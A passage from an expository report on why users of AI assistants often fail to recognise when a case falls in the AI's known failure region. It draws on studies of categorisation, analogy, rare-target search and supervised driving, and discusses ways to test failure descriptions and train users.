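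The same problem affects the subjects that participants had learned about. They scored only 47% on public relations after the teaching, even though a description named that subject. Some participants may have failed to apply the description, and others may have applied it to questions on which the model didn't follow its usual pattern. Only the first would be a failure to recognise that a question matched the description, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

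Five of each participant's questions fitted none of the descriptions. Participants recognised this 63% of the time, so in more than a third of these judgements they predicted success or failure without a relevant description. Before the teaching they scored zero, as expected, because they had not yet seen any descriptions. If the overall score included these questions, they would have added about 16 points to it (a quarter of 63), which is roughly the whole average gain. Participants would then still have improved on subjects such as global facts, but losses elsewhere would have cancelled most of that improvement.

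The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice. Repetition alone could hardly explain why their predictions improved on global facts but got much worse on moral scenarios, since they didn't learn the answers in between. It could have inflated the overall gain, however, as could participants' wish to please the researchers. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues recruited them after a pilot in which only two of six paid online workers seemed to understand the task. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, but its age matters less for whether people can match a description to a question.

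Participants probably did better than they would have in ordinary use, because they had just learned the descriptions and every question asked them to think about whether the AI would fail.

### A new case that looks like an old one

Psychologists have studied people who know a complete rule for sorting cases. Allen and Brooks published the best-known experiment in 1991, and *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes its design. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. In one version of the rule, an animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a Digger otherwise. Neck and tail length didn't matter.

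Participants practised the rule on eight animals, then sorted eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots, which sometimes changed its class. For example, a practised animal with six legs, a round body and no spots has one of the three features, so it is a Digger. The new animal that differs only in having spots has two, so it is a Builder.

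Participants were slower or less accurate when the new animal belonged to a different class from its twin, although anyone who only applied the rule would have found both kinds of new animal equally easy. In follow-up experiments with similar drawings, the difference in error rates was often 20 to 40 percentage points. The people in those experiments had not forgotten the rule, which stayed on the table in front of them throughout Thibaut and Gelaes's version.

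The lawyer's position may be similar. Suppose that last month she read a lease that made the tenant responsible for roof repairs, "save that" the landlord bore the cost of storm damage. The clause had one exception, and the assistant read it correctly. The new clause differs only in the words about blocked gutters, which put it inside the failure region. If she judges the new clause by its resemblance to the old one, she will accept the assistant's answer.

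She might not know that resemblance had influenced her. In his doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen (1990) describes related experiments with the same kind of animals. The effect persisted when participants put accuracy first and took much longer to answer. When he asked them what had caused their errors, fewer than half considered similarity to earlier animals.

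Participants in these experiments usually noticed a mistake as soon as they made it, which suggests they were still checking their answers against the rule. The lawyer could catch her mistake in the same way, but only if she goes back to the clause, and she may have no reason to do that once she has accepted the assistant's answer.

The original effect may be partly an artefact. Thibaut and Gelaes describe two reasons, unrelated to resemblance, why the look-alikes from the opposite class were harder to sort. Lacroix, Hélie and Larochelle had pointed out in 2000 that a person who checked legs, then body, then spots would always need the third feature for these animals, because the first two disagreed. For the other new animals, the first two were always enough. Allen and Brooks themselves had noticed that only those other animals included ones with all three features or none, which are especially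 easy to sort.

The effect disappeared when Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems in an experiment with 24 students. It came back in a second experiment, where each new animal differed from its twin in body shape instead of spots and people found the two more alike. Resemblance can therefore mislead people who know the rule, but it may have to be close.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends to text. Allen found no effect when he presented the animals as written lists of features, which counts against applying the result to the lawyer reading a contract clause. But a clause isn't much like a list of features. Standard wording makes leases look alike, and a lawyer may recognise a familiar clause as a whole before reading it closely. Nobody seems to have tested this with clauses and an AI that misreads some of them.

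Resemblance can also matter for a single phrase. In *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, Brooks and Hannah report five experiments in which familiar-looking features influenced people more than new-looking ones that fitted the rule equally well, even when people had the rule from the start. If the lawyer learned about exceptions to exceptions from clauses that used "except", she may not notice one that uses "save that", even though it fits the description just as well.

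In *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) gave people a perfect rule and some examples that followed it. Resemblance to the examples was irrelevant to the rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes two of their experiments. An object was an A if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. After seeing 12 examples three times each, participants sorted 96 new objects. Half of these resembled the examples in features that the rule did not mention, such as the shape of the body.

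Participants made few mistakes, between 5% and 9% on average. But among objects that fitted the rule, they were quicker to accept those that resembled the examples, and this effect persisted when they received feedback after every answer. A computer model that could choose between the rule and remembered examples learned from feedback to rely on the rule, but the examples continued to influence people. Hahn and colleagues conclude that people cannot switch this influence off. The evidence for that is stronger for speed than for errors, and a slower judgement does the lawyer little harm if it is correct.

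Judging a case by its resemblance to earlier ones is sometimes right. Allen found that memories of earlier cases helped when the rule was not perfectly predictive, and most failure descriptions are not. A lawyer who has seen the assistant misread a clause about service charges may be right to distrust it on a similar clause that the official warning doesn't cover.

### What a clause is about and how it is built

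A user can also match a description to the wrong features of a case. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics.

The undergraduates tended to group problems by *surface features*, meaning the objects and terms in them, with one group for "rotational things" and another for blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted by what Chi and colleagues call *deep structure*, the law of physics used to solve the problem. They put problems with quite different objects together because all of them could be solved using conservation of energy. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, so the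 undergraduates' mistake was using the wrong features, not sorting carelessly.

For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that mixed surface features and laws. Two were identical except for the final question, which changed the law needed to solve them. Two others mentioned energy, though the main law was conservation of momentum. One novice put these two in a group labelled "Conservation of Energy". He knew the name of the law and used it because the word "energy" appeared in the problem.

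Failure descriptions can also refer to a question's wording or to the structure of its solution. Stringham and colleagues gave a language model examples of the descriptions they wanted it to write. One was "contains negation words in the question", which any reader can check. Another was "involves computing an integral as an intermediary step", which only someone who knows how to solve the problem can recognise.

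"An exception to an exception" describes structure. These invented clauses show how far it can come apart from the wording.

| Clause | Uses exception words twice | Exception to an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant repairs the roof, except after a storm, unless the tenant let the gutters block. | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant repairs the roof, except after a storm and except where the landlord caused the damage. | Yes | No |
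| The tenant repairs the roof. The landlord pays for storm damage. A tenant who lets the gutters block pays for any storm damage that results. | No | Yes |
| The tenant repairs the roof and pays for storm damage. | No | No |

A lawyer who looked for repeated exception words would correctly flag the first clause, wrongly flag the second and miss the third. Sorting by topic would not help her, because all four clauses are about roofs.

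The lawyer is experienced at reading contracts, so the physics result suggests that she should see the structure. But the experts took time to see it, spending about 45 seconds on each problem in the first sort, compared with 30 for the undergraduates. People who use an AI to save time may not read a clause that closely.

Chi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college students could sometimes identify the type of an algebra problem from its first phrase. In their own work, one physicist had a law in mind after reading, on average, a fifth of a problem, and used the rest to confirm or reject it. The lawyer's roof clause opens like any repair clause and mentions the blocked gutters only at the end. If she classifies the clause from its opening and leaves the rest to the assistant, she skips the checking that made the physicist's early guess safe.

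People can recognise which words matter without working out what they imply. When Chi and colleagues asked people to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, experts and novices chose largely the same ones. The experts differed in what they worked out from those words, for example that no outside force was acting. Similarly, the lawyer could underline "save that" and "unless" without asking which of them limits the other.

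These studies were small, and the second reports individual people's sorts. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to students in three introductory classes, and their findings contrast with the original ones. The sharp division between novices and experts may therefore not hold for students in general. The distinction between surface and structure doesn't depend on that division, since even a few people who sort by the wrong features can show how a correct description gets misapplied.

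### Whether better wording would solve the problem

A developer could reply that these failures come from poorly written descriptions. If "sociology" misleads people about moral scenarios, the description should say that sociology doesn't include them. If lawyers don't think of "save that" as an exception, the warning should list the phrase.

Much of this is right. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, predictions got worse only on subjects that the descriptions left out. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* also reports low error rates, which show that people can apply a clear rule about visible features quite well. Suppose the lawyer misclassified 7% of the clauses inside the region and 7% of those outside it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where accepting every answer led to 105 errors and perfect recognition to 65, she would make about 77. Clear wording would then have achieved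 about 70% of the possible reduction in errors.

But a developer can't list everything a description does not cover. The exam questions in Stringham and colleagues' study came from a benchmark with 57 subjects, and users will apply "sociology" to whichever other subjects seem close to it. The developer could test descriptions on users to find the common mistakes, such as the one about moral scenarios, and then add exclusions. But each exclusion makes the description longer, and users also have to decide what the exclusion covers.

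The animal experiments are a more serious difficulty for the developer. The rule "six legs, an angular body and spots" could hardly be clearer, yet people with it in view still made mistakes when a new animal looked enough like an old one. Better wording wouldn't have helped, because they already understood the rule. Brooks and Hannah suggest that the loose rules people use in everyday life mainly direct attention while they learn from cases. If so, even a well-written failure description may only partly help users until they have seen some varied examples of what it describes.

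When a failure region depends on structure, the developer also has to choose between a description that is accurate and one that is easy to apply. "An exception to an exception" is accurate, but to apply it the lawyer has to work out which condition limits which, and by then she has done most of the work of finding out who pays. She can check for "two or more exception words" in a few seconds, but that description picks out a somewhat different set of clauses.

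The easier description can be just as useful as the accurate one. Suppose the lawyer uses the word rule and catches 80% of the region's clauses but wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the example of 1,000 cases, she would make 86.5 errors. If she read hurriedly with the accurate description, she might catch only half of the region's clauses and wrongly flag 2% of the others, which gives 87.7 errors. If she still wrongly flagged 2% of the others, she would have to catch more than about 53% of the region's clauses for the accurate description to do better.

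## When the warning does not come to mind

A good description and plenty of varied examples won't help the lawyer if she reads the answer about the roof and never wonders whether the clause is an exception to an exception. She would say yes within seconds if a colleague asked her, but nobody does. So she fails at the second of the six steps, which is to think of the rule while the case is in front of her.

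Knowledge is *inert* if a person can state it and apply it on request but doesn't use it when it would help. If the lawyer could recite the warning but couldn't tell which clauses it applied to when asked, her problem would be matching the description to the case, not inert knowledge.

### A story the students had just memorised

The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving*, in which Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of the 50 students in one control group found it.

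Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he splits his army and sends a small group down each road to arrive together. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what looked like a memory test, then tried the tumour problem a few minutes later. Twelve also read a sentence suggesting that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of them solved the problem. Only three of the other 15 solved it. Two of those three gave a partial solution and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted.

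Forgetting can't explain the difference. The students with the hint had recalled an average of 32.1 of the story's 43 ideas, and those without it had recalled 33.5.

A further experiment dropped the irrelevant stories, and more students made the connection. Of 37 students, two solved the tumour problem before reading about the fortress, 14 solved it after reading the story but before any hint, and 12 more solved it after the hint. Nearly half of those who solved it after reading the story therefore needed the hint. Students who had already spent ten minutes on the problem before reading the story were no more likely to see the connection.

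Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and found that students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story.

These results probably exaggerate the lawyer's difficulty in two ways. Nobody told the students that the fortress story would be useful, whereas the lawyer learned the warning in order to use it. A fortress also has little in common with a tumour, while her warning and her clause are both about exceptions in contracts. But she learned the warning weeks ago, and in 1986 Spencer and Weisberg found no sign that people used an earlier story on the tumour problem after a delay or a change of setting.

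The hint also gave students more help than a neutral question would, because they learned from it that one of the stories was likely to be useful. That is closer to telling the lawyer that her warning applies than to asking her whether it does. If she were only asked, she would still have to work out the answer herself, so the 11 successes out of 12 are best read as an upper limit on what asking could achieve.

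### What the main task draws attention to

Bauernschmidt compares noticing a useful analogy with *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something later. Prospective memory is *event-based* when the cue to act is an event, such as meeting the colleague for whom you have a message. A warning about an AI leaves the user with an intention of this kind. The lawyer is supposed to stop trusting the answer when she meets a nested exception, and she has to remember this while busy with something else.

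The psychologists Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein found that people notice such a cue more often when their main task already draws attention to it. In one version of the experiment, people decide whether words belong to categories and must also press a key when a particular item appears. They usually remember if the item is a whole word such as "tortoise", because they have to think about its meaning anyway. They forget more often if it is a syllable such as "tor", because the main task doesn't require them to look at syllables.

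This suggests that an AI could make a warning about itself harder to remember by taking over the work that would have reminded the user of its weakness. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it. A lawyer who works out for herself who pays for the roof has to trace what "unless" refers to, and so runs into the exception to an exception. If the assistant answers for her, she instead checks whether its paragraph about the landlord's duties is clear, sounds right and is fit to send to the client. She can do that without working out which condition limits which, and the paragraph need not mention more than one exception.

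If the inference is right, users might think of one warning far more often than another, even when they can apply both equally well if asked. Someone naming a woodpecker is already studying its markings, so a warning about two similar woodpeckers fits the task. A person reading an AI's description of an image has no reason to think about the image's size in pixels, even though size is as easy to check as any other feature.

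### Rare cases

Many failure regions are small, and people often miss things that seldom occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people searching images for a target in a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

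Some of these misses seem to come from habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who nearly always answer "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly. A lawyer who has accepted 40 answers in a row from an AI may likewise accept the next one too quickly.

Rarity may cause more misses when people are looking for members of a category, as a failure description requires, than when they are looking for a specific target. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people looked for both at the same time. When the two kinds were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the category members. When the category members were a quarter as common as the specific targets, people missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the category members.

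These tasks resemble reading a lease. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older research on watchkeeping. A clause stays on the page too, so the lawyer can miss a nested exception even with plenty of time to look at it.

Unlike the lawyer, whose job is to find out who pays, people in a search experiment know all along what they are looking for, because finding it is their whole job. The search results suggest that she would miss some rare cases even with the warning in mind, but they can't show how often it would come to mind. Some failure regions are also more common than one case in a hundred, though *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions that untrained people miss 40% or more of targets at prevalences of 10% or below.

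The same paper describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. This suggests that rarity makes people less willing to answer "present", as well as less likely to see the target. For a user of an AI, some of that reluctance is sensible, because she should tolerate fewer false alarms when the region is rare.

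### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether people act on a warning when the danger is in front of them. On a test track, Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead. Of the 106 participants, 76 took part in the two experiments in which the car would neither brake for an obstacle nor alert the driver to it. Sixteen of them read a short manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 were told in classroom training, about a week before the drive, that the car would not respond to certain obstacles.

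After half an hour, the car ahead swerved and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane, about three seconds away. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Five of the 16 who had read the manual crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who had classroom training. The two groups also differed in other ways, but the fuller training did not eliminate crashes.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. They found that telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference, since nine of the 30 drivers given that instruction crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. About half of those who crashed never steered at all. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently, so the crash rate comes from one group of people who all worked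 for the car's manufacturer.

It is less clear why they crashed. The warning may never have come to mind, which would be a recognition failure. Or a driver may have remembered the warning, seen that it covered objects like the bag, and still expected the car to steer round the bag. That would be a failure at the fifth step, which is deciding not to rely on the automation.

Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it would not. These drivers may have remembered the warning and still expected the car to act, or they may not have thought of the warning at all. The second explanation, a recognition failure, fits somewhat better with the 77% who said that they had not realised they needed to act or had realised too late.

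The best evidence for the other explanation comes from the interviews in the garbage-bag experiment with the manual, which suggest that at least some of the drivers had seen the bag and thought about what to do. One driver had been about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Two of the five who crashed said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers also commented that hitting something in a controlled test was probably not dangerous, which would not apply on a public road.

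Each explanation is probably true of different drivers. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a bag may have looked for a reason. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust alone was not enough to cause a crash.

If an expectation did override the warning, the drivers had little evidence for it. For half an hour they had seen the car follow another car along a clear road, from which they could tell very little about what it would do when it met an object in its lane.

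Sixteen drivers in DeGuzman's *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2019) learned to identify situations in which their car's automation would predictably fail. They changed how they monitored the car before these failures and took over sooner than they did when the automation failed unpredictably. So people can recall a known failure region while driving. The study was small and didn't compare trained drivers with untrained ones, so it can't show how many failures an ordinary warned driver would catch.

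### Errors that pass without comment

Conversation records give a rough idea of how often users outside experiments fail to notice an AI's errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked 62,557 as containing some failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

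Much of that 79% is due to short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. Even then, a user who says nothing may have noticed the mistake and left to look elsewhere. The failures also include answers that missed the user's goal, which may not contain an error.

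Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. No user read the new answers, so although the result is good evidence that the models improved, it provides almost no evidence about whether people now react more to errors.

These records don't show that any user knew of a failure region, and most silent users had probably never heard a specific warning. The study is still relevant because noticing her assistant's mistake reminds the lawyer of the warning for next time. When half or more of the failures pass without comment, many users may be missing those reminders. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where a user can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. A lawyer may wait years for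 an event, such as a storm, that exposes the mistake.

### Is it only inattention?

A sceptic could say that the lawyer was tired or distracted, and that "inert knowledge" is just inattention. Some of the evidence supports this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title by studying 60 people searching for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. In the driving experiments, Pipkorn and colleagues note that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half hour before the obstacle, a garbage bag, appeared. They were looking at the bag when they hit it, but they could still have been thinking about something else.

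The students in the fortress experiments were working on the tumour problem and writing down solutions, but they still didn't think of a story they had learned minutes earlier. Inattention does not easily explain this. A lawyer could likewise read the assistant's answer carefully, correct its grammar, and never think of the warning.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking users "Is this one of those cases?" just before each decision. The users would need to have learned the region and be able to give a better answer than the AI's. A second group would answer an unrelated question that takes equally careful reading, such as "Does this clause mention a date?" The table shows what each explanation predicts for a case inside the region.

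| Why she accepted the wrong answer | Her reply to "is this one of those cases?" | Her decision after replying | Does the unrelated question help as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning did not come to mind | Yes | She rejects the AI's answer | No |
| Her attention had drifted | Yes, once the question brings her back | She rejects the AI's answer | Yes, or nearly |
| She cannot match the description to the case | Often no | She accepts it as before | No |
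| She expects the AI to be right anyway | Yes | She accepts it as before | No |

The first two explanations predict the same effect from the question itself, so distinguishing them requires a comparison with the unrelated question. They also make different predictions about people who never learned the region. If the problem is inattention, any question that makes these people reread the clause should help them catch errors, including the AI's occasional errors outside the region. If the problem is an inert warning, asking "is this one of those cases?" should help only people who know which cases are meant.

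Real users will not fit exactly into one row. Warnings fail to come to mind partly because attention drifts, so the unrelated question would probably help somewhat, and the experimenter would have to measure how much more the specific question helps. The experimenter would also have to compare early cases with late ones, because users may stop checking. If cases in the failure region are rare, the right answer is nearly always "no", and after a hundred clauses users may be giving it without looking.

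Nobody seems to have run this test with a known failure region. The closest evidence is the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, in which participants still handed over many questions on topics the AI was bad at, even with their own lessons kept on the screen. But a lesson on a screen is easier to ignore than a question that needs a reply.

A higher hit rate would not be enough to show that the question worked, because being asked repeatedly about a danger can make people see it where it is absent. In the example of 1,000 cases, a user with a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms makes 85 errors. If the question raises her hit rate to 90% and her false alarm rate to 2%, she makes about 72. If her false alarm rate rises to 20% instead, she makes 96, which is more than she made without the question.

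## Ways to make a failure region easier to recognise

Asking users whether a case falls in the AI's known failure region helps only those who can answer correctly. Developers can make correct answers more likely by describing the region better or by giving users better practice in applying the description. Sometimes they can have software check instead.

### Testing a description before teaching it

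A developer can test whether people can apply a description of a failure region by asking them to sort cases with it. The sorters should not have helped write the description, and the cases should not have been used in writing it, because a description nearly always fits the cases that inspired it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly separates proposing an explanation of a model's errors from validating it.

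1. The developer decides which cases truly belong to the region, by a measurement, a record or the judgement of experts.
2. The sorters read the description in exactly the words that users will get, and see only what users will see.
3. Working alone, they mark each case as inside, outside or unclear.
4. The developer compares their answers with true membership and with each other.

Whether a case belongs to the failure region must not depend on whether the AI got it right, because the AI is often right inside the region. The people sorting cases also must not know more than users will, since anyone who knew the final diagnosis could pick out the collapsed lungs that had no chest drain.

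In an invented example, two groups of lawyers sort 200 new clauses, of which 40 contain an exception to an exception. One group has the description "complex clauses" and the other has "an exception to an exception". The table shows the average result for each group.

| Description | Of the region's 40 clauses, placed inside | Of the other 160, placed inside | Agreement with true membership | Cohen's kappa |
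|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Complex clauses" | 28 | 64 | 62% | 0.20 |
| "An exception to an exception" | 30 | 8 | 91% | 0.71 |

Simple agreement is misleading here, because a lawyer who placed every clause outside the region would agree with true membership 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The second group placed 19% of the clauses inside, and 20% truly belonged there, so c is 0.19 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.80, or 0.686. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686), or 0.71. The lawyer who placed everything outside would have a kappa of zero.

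The two groups have similar hit rates, 70% and 75%, but their false alarm rates are 40% and 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where accepting every answer led to 105 errors, a lawyer given the second description would make about 82. With the first, she would make 131, so she would be better off without the warning.

Stringham and colleagues' criteria for choosing what to teach don't distinguish these descriptions, because both refer to the same region. The region contains 60 of the AI's 105 errors, so its coverage is 57%. The AI gets 60 of the region's cases wrong and 40 right, so the error ratio is 1.5, three times their threshold. Their formulas define a group as all cases x for which has_pattern(p, x) is true, where p is the pattern. This definition assumes that somebody can tell whether a case has the pattern.

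Coverage and error ratio are still necessary. People might be able to tell perfectly which clauses are about parking, but a warning about those clauses would be useless if the AI reads them well. Stringham and colleagues also recognise that a group with very high coverage, such as "complex problem solving", may be too broad to act on.

A developer could combine the two approaches by calculating coverage and error ratio for the cases that sorters place inside the region. If the sorters' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, sorters using "complex clauses" would place 430 of the 1,000 cases inside, including 60 AI errors, for an error ratio of 0.16. Sorters using "an exception to an exception" would place 120 cases inside, including about 47 errors, for a ratio of 0.65. Only the second description passes the threshold of 0.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would choose the first, which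 covers 57% compared with 45% for the second, because sorters using it flag many more cases.

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of 11 languages read AI solutions to maths problems and judged whether the AI had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. A second speaker of each language judged the same wrong solutions, and agreement between the two readers (kappa) was 0.66. That is fairly good for such an abstract description, but the figure excludes the 15% of solutions that the second reader called unclear. The readers also had the correct answers, which users would not have.

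Developers could save time by having a language model do the sorting. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) ranked candidate descriptions by using a trained model to check how often each one held on a larger set of texts. But the model needs the same instructions as the people it stands in for. Beesetty's AI inspector had a kappa of only 0.15 with the second group of readers when it used its own longer instructions, but 0.64 when it used the readers' instructions word for word. A developer could use a model to discard the worst descriptions, but should still test the rest on people, who may not know everything the model knows.

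Sorters have the description in mind throughout, so their hit rate is probably higher than users' will be. If the region depends on a hidden feature, such as the scanner that took an X-ray, sorters will do little better than chance however the developer words the description. The test can't fix this, but the developer can learn from it not to rely on the warning.

### Varied and contrasting examples

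Examples that share a structure but differ in wording could stop a lawyer from looking only for the word "except". She also needs *near misses*, which resemble cases in the region but lie outside it. A clause with two exceptions, neither of which limits the other, is a near miss for an exception to an exception.

Research on learning, though not about AI, supports both kinds of example. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught people negotiation strategies using written cases. People who compared two cases of the same strategy were more likely to use it in a later negotiation than people who studied the cases separately. Nobody reminded them of the strategy when they needed it, so the finding is relevant to warnings that don't come to mind.

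Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed people paintings by 12 artists. They showed some artists' paintings one after another and mixed the rest with other artists' work. People were better at identifying the artist of a new painting when they had studied that artist's work in the mixed order. Yet most thought seeing one artist at a time had worked at least as well.

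Neither experiment tested AI failure regions. The negotiators had to use a strategy, not judge whether an AI would fail, and the people studying paintings had no stated rule to apply. The results make it plausible that the lawyer would benefit from comparing differently worded exceptions and from seeing them mixed with near misses, but they can't show how much.

An experiment in *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) comes closer. Participants guessed how an AI would answer a question about a photograph. In one version of the training, they saw four to 16 photographs together, all of which had led the AI to give the same answer. In the other, they saw one photograph at a time.

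| Training | Correct guesses during training | Correct guesses on new single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs grouped by the AI's answer | 68.7% | 41.6% |
| One photograph at a time | 49.3% | 51.1% |

Grouping made the training easier but the later guesses worse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that participants looked for what the photographs in a group had in common and paid less attention to the details of each one. The grouped training also differed more from the test, which showed single photographs, and that could explain some of the gap. Either way, a developer can't reliably judge training by how well users do during it.

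This is compatible with the benefit of comparing cases, because the negotiators compared two cases to understand a strategy, while the photographs showed only what the AI's answers had in common and never where a pattern stopped. A lawyer who saw 16 nested exceptions on one page would have the same difficulty, because she could not learn from them to exclude a clause with two separate exceptions.

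Examples can't teach a user to see a feature that the case doesn't show. When membership in the failure region depends on the answer, examples can still help by making the user better at the task. A radiologist who studies untreated collapsed lungs alongside healthy ones will improve at finding the collapsed ones herself, with or without the AI.

### Practice in predicting failures

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested whether practice helps people predict when an AI will fail. Each participant was given one question, such as "How many people are there?", and predicted for 100 photographs whether the AI would answer it correctly, without seeing its answer. During the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction whether the AI had been right. On the remaining 50, these participants predicted correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had received no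 feedback. Always predicting success would have been right 58% of the time.

People had something to learn because they initially overestimated the AI. A separate group of 88 people expected it to answer correctly 75% of the time, when the true figure was about 62%. They often expected it to succeed at counting, which it did poorly.

The improvement is encouraging but probably too large to expect elsewhere. The comparison included only 28 people, split between this task and guessing the AI's exact answers, and everyone practised on the question they were later tested on. Participants may also have developed a feel for the AI's mistakes without being able to state a rule, so the experiment doesn't show that practice helps people apply a description they already know. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study did have descriptions, but they learned and practised them in the same session,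 so that study can't separate the effect of practice from that of learning the descriptions.

The AI in the 2017 study failed often, so 50 photographs included plenty of failures to learn from. In the example of 1,000 cases, 50 random ones would contain only five from the failure region, and the AI would get about three of those wrong. A developer would have to include more cases from the region and tell users how rare they are in ordinary work. Users who weren't told might expect these cases too often and raise too many false alarms.

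Feedback should also include whether the case fell in the known failure region. When the assistant reads a nested exception correctly, the lawyer should still learn that the clause was in the region, so that she doesn't conclude that the warning applies to fewer clauses than it does.

Ordinary use is a poor substitute for this practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a language model to its overall accuracy when they learned the right answer to each question. But people usually consult a language model about things they don't know, and they may learn the right answer late or never, a problem the paper also raises.

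Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried showing participants how confident the AI was in its top five answers, or which parts of the photograph and question had influenced it. Neither significantly improved predictions beyond what feedback had achieved. While piloting the tasks, the researchers had found it easy to see patterns in these displays that may not have been there.

A small neural network made better use of the AI's confidence. It was trained on the probabilities that the AI gave to its 1,000 possible answers, and it predicted success or failure correctly 81% of the time. The comparison isn't fair, because the network learned from tens of thousands of examples instead of 50, but the result suggests that software can sometimes recognise failures from information that people can't use well.

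### Software that sorts the cases

If people can write a rule that software can apply, nobody has to remember the rule or notice when it applies. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this for moderating online comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In *conditional delegation*, people decide in advance which kinds of case an AI may act on. The rules in this study were keywords. A participant searched for a word, looked at how the AI classified comments containing it, and added the word to a list if the AI seemed reliable on them. Software then reported a comment only if it contained a listed word and the AI classified it as toxic.

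The analysis covered 234 online workers, who each had to write at least ten rules. Some worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the AI's training data, and others with comments from Reddit, on which the AI was much less accurate. A comparison group wrote rules without the AI, listing words so that software would report every comment containing one of them. Participants had no figures for the AI's accuracy.

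On both websites, a larger share of the reported comments were truly toxic when the AI acted only on comments that matched people's keyword rules than when it acted on all comments. Combining the AI with the rules also worked better than the rules alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Wikipedia, even "you" was a useful rule, because the AI could detect when the word was part of a personal attack.

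With Reddit comments, giving participants a list of the words that most often influenced the AI backfired. They tended to copy these words into their rules, including a swearword that Reddit users often write in harmless comments. Taken together, their rules were less precise than those of participants who saw only the AI's classifications.

These rules mark where to trust an AI rather than where it fails. This is a safer default because the AI won't act on cases in an undiscovered failure region unless a rule happens to include them. The drawback is that the AI does nothing with cases that no rule covers. Lai and colleagues gave little weight to toxic comments that went unreported for this reason, since volunteer moderators can't catch everything anyway, but a hospital would have to take missed collapsed lungs more seriously.

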